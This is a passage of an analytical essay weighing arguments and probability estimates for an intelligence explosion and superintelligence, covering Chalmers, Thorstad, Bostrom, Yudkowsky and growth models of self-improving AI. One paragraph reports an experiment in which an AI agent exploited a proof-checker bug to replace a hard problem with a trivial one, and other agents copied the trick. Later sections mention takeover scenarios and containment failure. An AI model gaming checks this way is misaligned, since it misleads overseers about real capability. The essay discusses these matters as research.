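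The bicycle objection applies here. Developers might keep making pre-trained models cheaper, faster and more reliable without producing anything more intelligent than the people whose writing the models learned from. Chalmers remarks that almost every program can be improved, but that does not resolve the objection, because the improvement might not be in intelligence.

Some evidence suggests that learning systems do not naturally stop improving at the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mainly at Google DeepMind, cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It searched for moves better than its first guess, trained on the results to improve its next first guess, and repeated the process until it far surpassed people. However, AlphaZero's games could be scored without error because the rules determine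 who won. Developers can copy the method where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, but it is harder to apply to questions that take years to settle.

Genewein and colleagues also report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach will not reach human-level AGI without additions. The additions they list are the ability to keep learning after training, better memory, and more reliable decision-making in changing environments. Any of these could be the missing component that the bicycle analogy requires, and they come from researchers who take superintelligence seriously. They treat most of these additions as extensions of present methods, much as researchers fixed the perceptron by adding a layer, but allow that some faults may need a more radical change.

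Chalmers argues that even if the first AI comes from a method that is not extendible, it would still help people find an extendible method, for instance by running at high speed or in large groups. This argument is more persuasive than the claim that machine learning must be extendible, and it is closer to what AI companies now plan. But it makes premise 2 depend on how much automated researchers can achieve, which Chalmers had left for premise 3.

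### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is Good's argument in a more precise form. Suppose people build a system δ times as intelligent as themselves, where δ is greater than 1. That system is better at design than its creators, so it can build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and the successor can do the same. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

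If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th passes 100 times the starting level. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The first step is the same in both cases, so a single success at self-improvement would not show which case we were in.

Gains can also shrink without ever reaching a ceiling. If the nth generation adds 10% divided by n, intelligence grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, in general, for growth to become infinite in a finite time, the waiting times between generations must add up to a finite total while the gains add up to an infinite one. Diminishing gains therefore do not rule out an explosion by themselves. Whether one occurs depends on how quickly the gains diminish and how much faster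 each generation arrives. The staged argument needs only a large finite gain, and Chalmers likewise limits the thesis to as many generations as superintelligence requires.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require a single scale of intelligence, which answers part of Kelly's objection that intelligence has many dimensions. It requires only one ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability. In his example, if better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability will explode whether or not anyone can define intelligence. Other abilities will improve too only if they are correlated with programming ability, so a system could become a superb programmer without becoming much better at biology or diplomacy.

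Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He calls the difference in their design abilities relatively small, yet Turing helped to create the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. He concedes that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

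The fullest reply is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad. The hypothesis is that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He criticizes the later premises, so even someone who accepts the AGI premise has to answer his criticism.

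Thorstad begins with how much growth the hypothesis requires. An intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for most versions of the hypothesis. In a model that Bostrom uses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, exceeds a thousand times its starting level in under 18 months, and then grows toward infinity. Thorstad points out that such curves tend to flatten. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve of this kind to world population, and it implied that population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects population to level off at around 11 billion. So even if defenders of the hypothesis can show that growth has accelerated, they still need a reason to think the acceleration will last.

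Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are hard to catch. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem, not the people working on it.

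Bottlenecks are another difficulty. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times faster. Better AI may depend on new chips, which depend on mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Some physical limits are also close, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

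Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

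This argument is weaker than it looks, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had similarly noted that any measure on which his argument succeeds can be rescaled, for instance by taking logarithms, so that the argument fails. But this also weakens the other side, because "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone chooses a scale and explains what a system at that point could do, as Thorstad asks defenders to do.

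Thorstad is more convincing about the defenders' evidence. He objects that Chalmers's comparison with Turing uses a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but did not design computers. Both criticisms are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

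Bostrom's evidence also fails to support his assumption that AI gets easier to improve as it advances. He calculates the rate of improvement by dividing the effort that goes into improving AI by its "recalcitrance", the effort that each unit of improvement takes. To get growth that heads to infinity, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. His evidence is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubled every 18 months with constant effort, each unit of improvement would be getting easier. But by Thorstad's figures, effort had to rise 18-fold to keep the doublings going.

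### How much the replies recover

Falling research productivity is compatible with rapid progress. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies kept hiring more researchers and spending more money. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, 18 times as many automated researchers would cost the same as the original number after about 15 months. The pace of progress depends on whether research effort or difficulty grows faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches the same result formally, finding that an explosion occurs when returns to research exceed a threshold.

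This reply answers the fishing argument much better than the one about bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues limit the reply to the thinking part of research, so it doesn't address Kelly's point that inventing a better mind also takes experiments. Bottlenecks are Thorstad's strongest objection.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a response to the recent criticism, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also offer evidence and a mathematical model in support of the strong version. A talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs "highly improbable", but presents it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

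The distinction is sound and limits how much Thorstad's criticism proves. The staged argument requires AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, and that may take far less than the thousandfold increase he has in mind. A burst of progress that lasted two years and then faded would refute his version of the hypothesis but satisfy all three premises. However, the burst might instead fade after two months, so this possibility does not establish the weak version. Defenders still need measurements of how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

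Thorstad also asks for extraordinary evidence because he thinks the growth claims are extraordinary. That is reasonable for the claim that intelligence will approach infinity within 18 months. It is harder to say how likely we should consider a few years of unusually fast progress before looking at the evidence, and much of the dispute comes from different initial estimates of that probability.

### Whether Bostrom assumes the speed he sets out to prove

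*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Bostrom of circular reasoning. It says each of his arguments for a takeoff of days or hours is plausible only if some part of the process is already fast. The first example is an AI with two subsystems, one of which improves rapidly but adds nothing to the AI's overall performance until it passes a threshold, when overall progress could accelerate sharply. The post replies that this only redescribes a fast takeoff, because Bostrom gives no reason to expect the subsystem to improve within days.

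A small model helps to test the charge. Suppose an AI can tackle any problem with either specialised techniques or general reasoning, and its overall ability is that of the better method. The specialised techniques start with an ability of 100 and improve by 10% a year, while general reasoning starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Specialised techniques | General reasoning | Overall ability | Growth in the past year |
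|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 177 | 64 | 177 | 10% |
| 7 | 195 | 128 | 195 | 10% |
| 8 | 214 | 256 | 256 | 31% |
| 9 | 236 | 512 | 512 | 100% |
| 10 | 259 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |

Overall growth rises from 10% to 100% a year although neither subsystem accelerates. This shows, without circularity, that progress may suddenly speed up, and it is useful because someone who tracked only overall ability for seven years would have had no warning. But after the change, the AI improves exactly as fast as its general reasoning does, so a takeoff of days would require general reasoning to double within hours. Supposing that it does would assume what Bostrom needs to show, so the charge of circularity holds against the claim about days.

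Slow progress could also produce an immediate jump if general reasoning were useless until it passed a threshold near completion, much as the bicycle with a small wing stays on the ground until about 40 m/s. The assumption would then be about the size of the jump instead of the speed of the subsystem, and it would also need evidence.

The post also disputes Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could cross the whole range of human intelligence quickly because that range may be a narrow band on a much longer scale. It answers that a short distance on that scale gives no indication of how long the crossing takes. A commenter objected that any sensible measure of the distance should have some relation to the time, which is true but is far from enough to show that the crossing takes days. In response to the idea that a new AI could leap ahead by moving to much better hardware, the post points out that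 researchers with a promising system would already be using the best hardware they could get. This has largely proved right about training, though the chips that train a model can afterwards run many copies of it.

None of this is an argument against a takeoff of one or two years. Aschenbrenner's argument relies on a large automated workforce, not on a hidden subsystem or an overnight leap, so it has to be judged on what such a workforce could do.

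### Going above the human level

One objection would defeat premise 3 no matter how fast AI improved. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that the ability to explain things is all-or-nothing. His argument starts with computers. A cheap laptop can run any program a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory, because both are universal machines. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, so a person with enough time and aids such as writing could understand anything that can be understood. Other minds could be faster or have better memories, but none could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. If he is right, AI++ as Chalmers defines it cannot exist.

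The theorem about computers has been proved, but its extension to human understanding is a conjecture. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Murray Shanahan describes one way a mind might be qualitatively better than ours. He argues that human thought has a built-in commitment to dividing the world into subject and object, and that an AI without our biological heritage could overcome it. This makes a difference in kind easier to imagine, but it is not clear that a mind free of that division would be better at designing AI.

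Even if Deutsch is right, it makes little difference to most of what people fear or hope for from superintelligence. His claim of universality allows people unlimited time, but a proof that would take a person 10,000 years is out of reach in practice. Genewein and colleagues face the same problem when they define superintelligence by comparison with people. With no limits on time or tools, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. They therefore require a superintelligence to at least outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

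Many fast copies of an AI could in principle meet that standard without any one of them being brilliant. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 years of work. Ten thousand copies of an expert-level AI, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, would do the same amount in one year. Unlike people, an AI can also be copied together with everything it has learned, and the copies can pool what they learn afterwards. Chalmers would not count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence, so he and Genewein's team could disagree about whether the same system was superintelligent.

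It is uncertain how much copies would add. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagines duplicating Ava, a talented AI researcher. He expects her copies to do at least as well as the same number of new recruits, because a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. A critic replied that a firm staffed only by Avas would have all her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Training the copies on different material might help. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether large groups of similar models can achieve much more together than separately.

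One version of Deutsch's view is more troublesome for the staged argument. If the ability to explain is all-or-nothing, today's models might lack it. *From AGI to ASI* describes an "abstraction barrier", co-author Alexander Lerchner's suggestion that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report imagines a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton, and judges it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. That seems plausible, but no individual person of that period could have done so either. It took generations of people running experiments and building on one another's work, and the thought experiment does not show what a large group of AI systems could do if they were allowed to work the same way.

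### Routes that do not need self-improvement

Most of the debate between Chalmers, Bostrom and Thorstad concerns AI that improves itself. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate together, and only the last depends on self-improvement:

- Scaling: developers use more computing power, larger models and more data.
- Paradigm shifts: researchers discover substantially different methods.
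- Collectives: many AGIs work together, as people do in companies and markets, and achieve more than any one of them could.
- Recursive improvement: AI helps to build better AI.

The scaling estimate shows what could happen without recursive improvement. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, rounded down to 10 in the report. Ten years at that rate would increase it ten-billion-fold. The full increase is unlikely, because annual spending would have to grow about 9,500-fold, and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If spending stayed constant, the computing cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year, by the report's estimate. After ten years, work that costs a billion dollars today would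 cost about a thousand dollars.

If AGI arrived at the start of such a decade, the same budget could pay for about a million times as many copies by the end. Thorstad's doubts about returns still apply to this route, though his doubts about self-improvement do not. If each further gain in ability takes ten times as much computing as the last, tenfold annual growth in computing produces one such gain a year, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. The routes without recursive improvement therefore support the superintelligence premise more than the speed premise.

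Genewein and colleagues also list seven frictions, each with something that might offset it, and conclude that nobody yet knows which would win.

| Friction | Why it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training material runs short | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy cannot keep pace | Revenue from AI and greater efficiency |
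| Neural networks | The present approach cannot reach AGI | Extensions of it, or new methods |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | Automated researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Models cannot form new concepts | Large groups of AIs, or learning from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score general ability above the human level | AI that helps to build and check tests |
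| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

Evaluation has received less attention than the others, and it is especially serious for recursive improvement, because a system must be able to tell better successors from worse ones to keep improving. The report describes an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improving system with a faulty test could likewise keep raising its scores without becoming more capable.

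The last friction is one of Chalmers's "defeaters", the things that could prevent an intelligence explosion. He thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will or a decision to prevent the next step, ahead of any limit on intelligence itself. He also doubted that people could maintain such a ban indefinitely. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would probably not try to impose one, for fear that another country would get there first.

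## Multiplying the probabilities of the steps

Someone can find every step of the staged argument likely and still be wrong to expect its conclusion. The probability that all the steps happen is never higher than that of the least likely step, and it is usually much lower. Suppose there is a 70% chance that pre-trained models reach AGI, a 70% chance that superintelligence follows if they do, and a 70% chance that the transition is quick if it happens. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%.

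For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Every factor after the first is conditional: it is the chance of a step in a world where the earlier steps have already happened, and that world may be very different from ours. For example, someone might doubt that present models will reach AGI because they seem to lack some component. The second factor is the chance of superintelligence in a world where AGI has arrived, so either the models never lacked the component or somebody found it. Lowering the second factor because of the missing component would count the same doubt twice.

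### A 0.4% chance by 2043

The fullest attempt to multiply out such a chain comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. This includes physical work, so it is a much higher bar than AGI as most people define it. They estimate ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

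| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
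| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Running costs, learning speed and production reduce the final probability the most. Their probabilities multiply to about 3%, and those of the other seven factors to about 14%. Those seven include the five possible derailments, which have a smaller effect because the chance of avoiding all of them is 38%.

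The cost estimate starts from the human brain, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. An earlier estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra was about 10¹⁵. They raise it a thousandfold because, in one study, it took about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. They raise it another hundredfold because a neuron fires about once a second but could fire 100 times, and they think it also computes when it does not fire. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour. Matching a brain would therefore take 100,000 to a million chips and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so costs would have to fall roughly 100,000-fold to meet the $25 target. On Cotra's figure, one chip would have been enough, and an AGI as efficient as the brain would already have met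 the target.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not know how much computation AGI would need compared with a brain, so they spread their probability evenly over ten ranges, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain's computation or less to a hundred thousand times a brain's or more. They also expect chips to become 10 to 100 times cheaper per operation. Combining the two estimates gives the 16%. Nearly 10 of those 16 percentage points come from the lowest range, where almost any improvement in chips is enough. The smallest factor in the chain therefore mostly reflects ignorance rather than evidence that cheap AGI is unlikely.

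Costs seem to have fallen faster since then than they assumed. They projected that computing per dollar would grow by about 27% a year, or 38-fold in 15 years. Genewein and colleagues estimate 50% a year, which would make it more than 400-fold. They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a 100,000-fold fall takes a little over eight years, so one that began in 2023 would finish around 2031. This comparison somewhat favors the optimists, because the fourfold rate applies to tasks that models can already do, and nobody knows how much computing the first AGI will need. Even so, 16% now looks too low.

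On algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that "something fundamental is missing". Researchers had mapped all 302 neurons of a tiny worm, but after a decade of work they could not make a simulated worm crawl or eat. Developers of self-driving cars had missed one deadline after another. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called it obvious that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, possibly ten, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. These cases show that a promising demonstration can come many years before a reliable product. They are weaker evidence that something fundamental is missing, and the self-driving example is out of date, since Waymo now runs paid driverless taxis in several American cities.

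The 40% for learning speed assumes that many skills take years of practice in real time. An AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another, improving each time, any faster than a person can. But developers have since trained models on huge numbers of programming and mathematics problems in parallel, with computers checking the answers, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete has grown rapidly. The 40% therefore looks too low for work that a computer can check, though it may still be reasonable for skills like cooking that require practice in real time.

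Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that early AI would do much to speed up the remaining steps. In a comment on the forum version of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they said they had tried to allow for better narrow AI and expensive human-level AGI, but did not expect either to cause an explosion in the building of factories and power stations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median estimate that AI assistance already doubles the speed of coding, but that does not mean chip factories can be built faster.

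The 0.4% is not an estimate of the chance of AGI, let alone superintelligence, because the paper's definition excludes even a superhuman AI that costs too much to replace ordinary workers. An automated AI researcher needs no robot body and could be worth far more than $25 an hour. Without the steps for robots, mass production and the $25 target, the remaining factors multiply to about 9%. This figure is rough, because the later estimates assume that the omitted steps have happened. Cost still matters to the staged argument, because Aschenbrenner's scenario needs hundreds of millions of copies, and no company could run them at $250,000 an hour each.

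### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had already warned against this style of argument in 2016, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Once Trump had survived four of them, the same method implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, while betting markets gave him 74%.

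Yudkowsky thinks Silver judged the later stages as they looked in August, without imagining how strong a candidate would have to be to get that far. People who argue this way also tend to forget that other routes to the outcome may skip some of the listed stages. They avoid probabilities close to 100%, so a long enough list makes any outcome look unlikely. Ten stages at 80% each give 11%, while ten at 95% give 60%. The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, presumably because 95% sounds rash to them even when it is right.

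The name "fallacy" is misleading, because multiplying the probabilities gives the correct result when each probability is correct. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that calling the method a fallacy made it too easy to dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One commenter quoted there recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

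Another commenter gave a good example of why it is difficult. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, had listed about 30 ways cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) could fail. His estimates implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be successfully frozen and kept frozen until someone tried to revive them. If those steps did go well, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would make revival more likely too, so Kaufman would have had to adjust his numbers for the later steps.

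Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Silver's forecast as a warning about this problem and argue that they avoided his mistakes. For instance, they raised their estimates for war and regulation because a government that saw a rival approaching AGI might panic. They also applied the same framework to 2100 and got 41%, which shows that a long chain does not always produce a tiny probability.

Their estimate for chip production suggests that they still did not condition fully. They treat a very wide range of computing needs as equally likely. But by their own calculation, in about three-fifths of the cases where AGI is cheap enough, it is cheap because it needs at most 10¹⁶ operations a second, the bottom of the range they use for running AGIs. In those cases the world would need far fewer chips to run AGIs, though training might still take a great many, so their 46% estimate for chip production should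 probably be higher. This correction would not justify the judges' estimates, because even certainty about production would raise the total only to 0.9%.

A more serious problem is that the framework might be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure the framework is right and would otherwise put the probability at 20%, which is within the judges' range. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.4%, which is about six times the original figure. A very low probability is hard to defend unless one is almost certain of the model that produced it.

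### How success at one step changes the next

A simple case shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In the favourable world, present methods lack nothing important, and each of three steps succeeds with probability 0.95. In the unfavourable world, something important is missing, and each step succeeds with probability 0.3. Within each world, the steps are independent.

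Before any evidence arrives, each step has a probability of (0.95 + 0.3)/2 = 0.625. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives 0.625³, or 24%. But the chance that all three succeed is 44%, the average of 0.95³ = 0.857 in the favourable world and 0.3³ = 0.027 in the unfavourable one.

The first calculation goes wrong because it ignores what each success reveals about which world we are in:

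| Step | Chance that the world is favourable, before the step | Chance that the step succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76% | 79.4% |
| 3 | 91% | 89.1% |

The conditional probabilities in the last column multiply to 44%. With ten steps instead of three, the careless method gives 0.9% and the correct one gives 30%, so the error grows with the number of steps.

Conditioning can also lower the total probability. If progress towards AGI makes war more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believe, then multiplying the chance of that progress by today's chance of peace overestimates the chance of both. A critic who finds that an estimate ignores these connections therefore also has to show whether it is too high or too low.

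### When there is more than one route

Although each extra step that an outcome requires can only lower its probability, extra routes to the outcome can only raise it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) uses this point to answer critics who say that an AI catastrophe requires a long series of events, arguing that any one of several pathways could be enough. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) says that most discussion has focused on a single scenario, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world.

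*Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) describes several ways a takeoff could happen. A new AI might find a great deal of spare computing power to run on, speed itself up with faster hardware, or improve its own software. These alternatives make the superintelligence premise more probable, as do the four routes that Genewein and colleagues describe. Some of Sotala's other pathways lead to catastrophe through AI well short of superintelligence. They are a reason to worry about AI, but they do not support the staged argument.

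In the example above, the three steps together had a 44% chance of success. Suppose a second route to the same end has a 20% chance. If the two routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.56 × 0.8), or about 55%. But the second route's chance probably also depends on which world we are in. Suppose it is 35% in the favourable world and 5% in the unfavourable one. The average is still 20%, but the chance that at least one route works falls to 49%.

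Treating routes to an outcome as independent can overstate its probability, just as multiplying unconditional probabilities can understate it. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each would give about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, so someone who wants a high number can get one by listing more routes. If all ten would fail for the same reason, the chance could be close to 10%.

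A fault tree keeps track of both required steps and alternative routes. Engineers use these diagrams to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. An event below an AND gate happens only if everything feeding into the gate happens, while an OR gate needs just one of its inputs. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a self-improving AI that destroys or gravely harms humanity. Six conditions must all hold:

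- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Someone creates a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Only the first two conditions belong to the staged argument, and the second can be met in many ways. The seed could be an AGI, a system that is good at AI research but below the human level at most other things, a design based partly on the brain, or a complete emulation of one. Emulation in turn requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model, and running the model. So even if pre-trained models never reach AGI, superintelligence could arrive another way, although the AGI premise would then be false.

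Adding routes to a seed AI can raise the total probability only so far, because every route in the tree also depends on the first condition, that self-improvement can produce superintelligence. If that condition has a 40% chance of being true, the total cannot exceed 40%, however many routes there are. Thorstad's doubts about diminishing returns concern this condition, so listing more ways to build a seed AI does not answer them.

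Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) also gives a logical formula for a fast catastrophe without calculating a probability from it. Its chain starts with a superintelligent AI, which must either already have the knowledge it needs or be able to acquire it quickly. If the chance that it already knows enough is 30%, and the chance that it can otherwise learn quickly is 50%, this knowledge step has a probability of 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5), or 65%. Leaving out the second option would reduce that to 30%.

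### What the arithmetic can test

Multiplying probabilities is most useful for checking a single detailed scenario. People tend to find a scenario more believable as it gains detail, though each added detail makes it less probable. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2027 a 50% chance cannot consistently give more than 50% to AGI by 2027 followed by hundreds of millions of automated researchers and a decade of progress in one year. Writing down a number for each part makes this overconfidence easy to see. It also helps people find where they disagree, as with the estimates of the brain's computing power, which differed by a factor of 100,000.

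Multiplying the probabilities cannot show whether any one step is sound. Someone in the 1890s might have given a bicycle a 95% chance of getting better tyres, a 95% chance of getting a lighter frame, and a 95% chance of taking off once it had both. These multiply correctly to 86%, but the last probability should have been zero because the machine had no wing. Similarly, a forecaster can give the speed premise 95% or 30% and multiply correctly either way.

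## Growth models of self-improving AI

The speed premise depends on a loop in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. If each turn of the loop adds more than the last, progress accelerates, and if each adds less, it fades. Bostrom's equation is the simplest model of this loop:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort applied, and recalcitrance is the effort that each unit of improvement takes. The result depends on how both change as intelligence, I, rises:

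- If both stay constant, I rises in a straight line.
- If the system does the work itself, effort grows in proportion to I. With constant recalcitrance, I then doubles at regular intervals.
- If recalcitrance also halves each time I doubles, the rate of improvement is proportional to I², and I heads for infinity at a finite date.
- If recalcitrance instead doubles each time I doubles, it cancels out the extra effort, and I rises in a straight line again.

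The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever makes the two sides equal. Using it to forecast growth requires evidence about how recalcitrance changes.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the missing quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system gains by using its present abilities to improve itself. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction could sustain itself only if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was at least 1. Fermi raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

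The growth was this slow only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If k had reached 1.0006 without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determines whether the reaction grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

Yudkowsky then describes three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns are logarithmic. If 1,000 units of work produce an improvement of about 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000), reinvesting that improvement raises the figure only to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually until the economy doubles every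 month to a year. In an "intelligence explosion", AI can enlarge, speed up and redesign the mind that does the inventing, which no earlier inventor could do. Yudkowsky defends the third view, but his main request is for others to turn such views into explicit curves that evidence could contradict.

### The model in common use

Economists already had a suitable curve. Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that researchers now apply to AI. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of computers, and let E be research effort. The model is

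growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

up to a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. With a fixed human workforce and any β above zero, progress slows down.

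Now suppose that AI can replace every researcher. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The usual way to express this is the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, so growth speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, and the first doubling as the unit of time, the totals are:

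| | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Time for 2 doublings | 1.9 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Time for 5 doublings | 3.9 | 5 | 7.3 |
| Time for 10 doublings | 5.8 | 10 | 25 |
| Time for 20 doublings | 7.2 | 20 | 164 |

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take a little over two years at r = 1.25 and about nine years at r = 0.8. But the first two doublings take almost the same time in all three columns.

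Fermi's pile grows exponentially when k is steadily above 1, whereas software grows faster than exponentially when r is above 1. Software with r below 1 still improves, but its percentage rate of improvement keeps falling.

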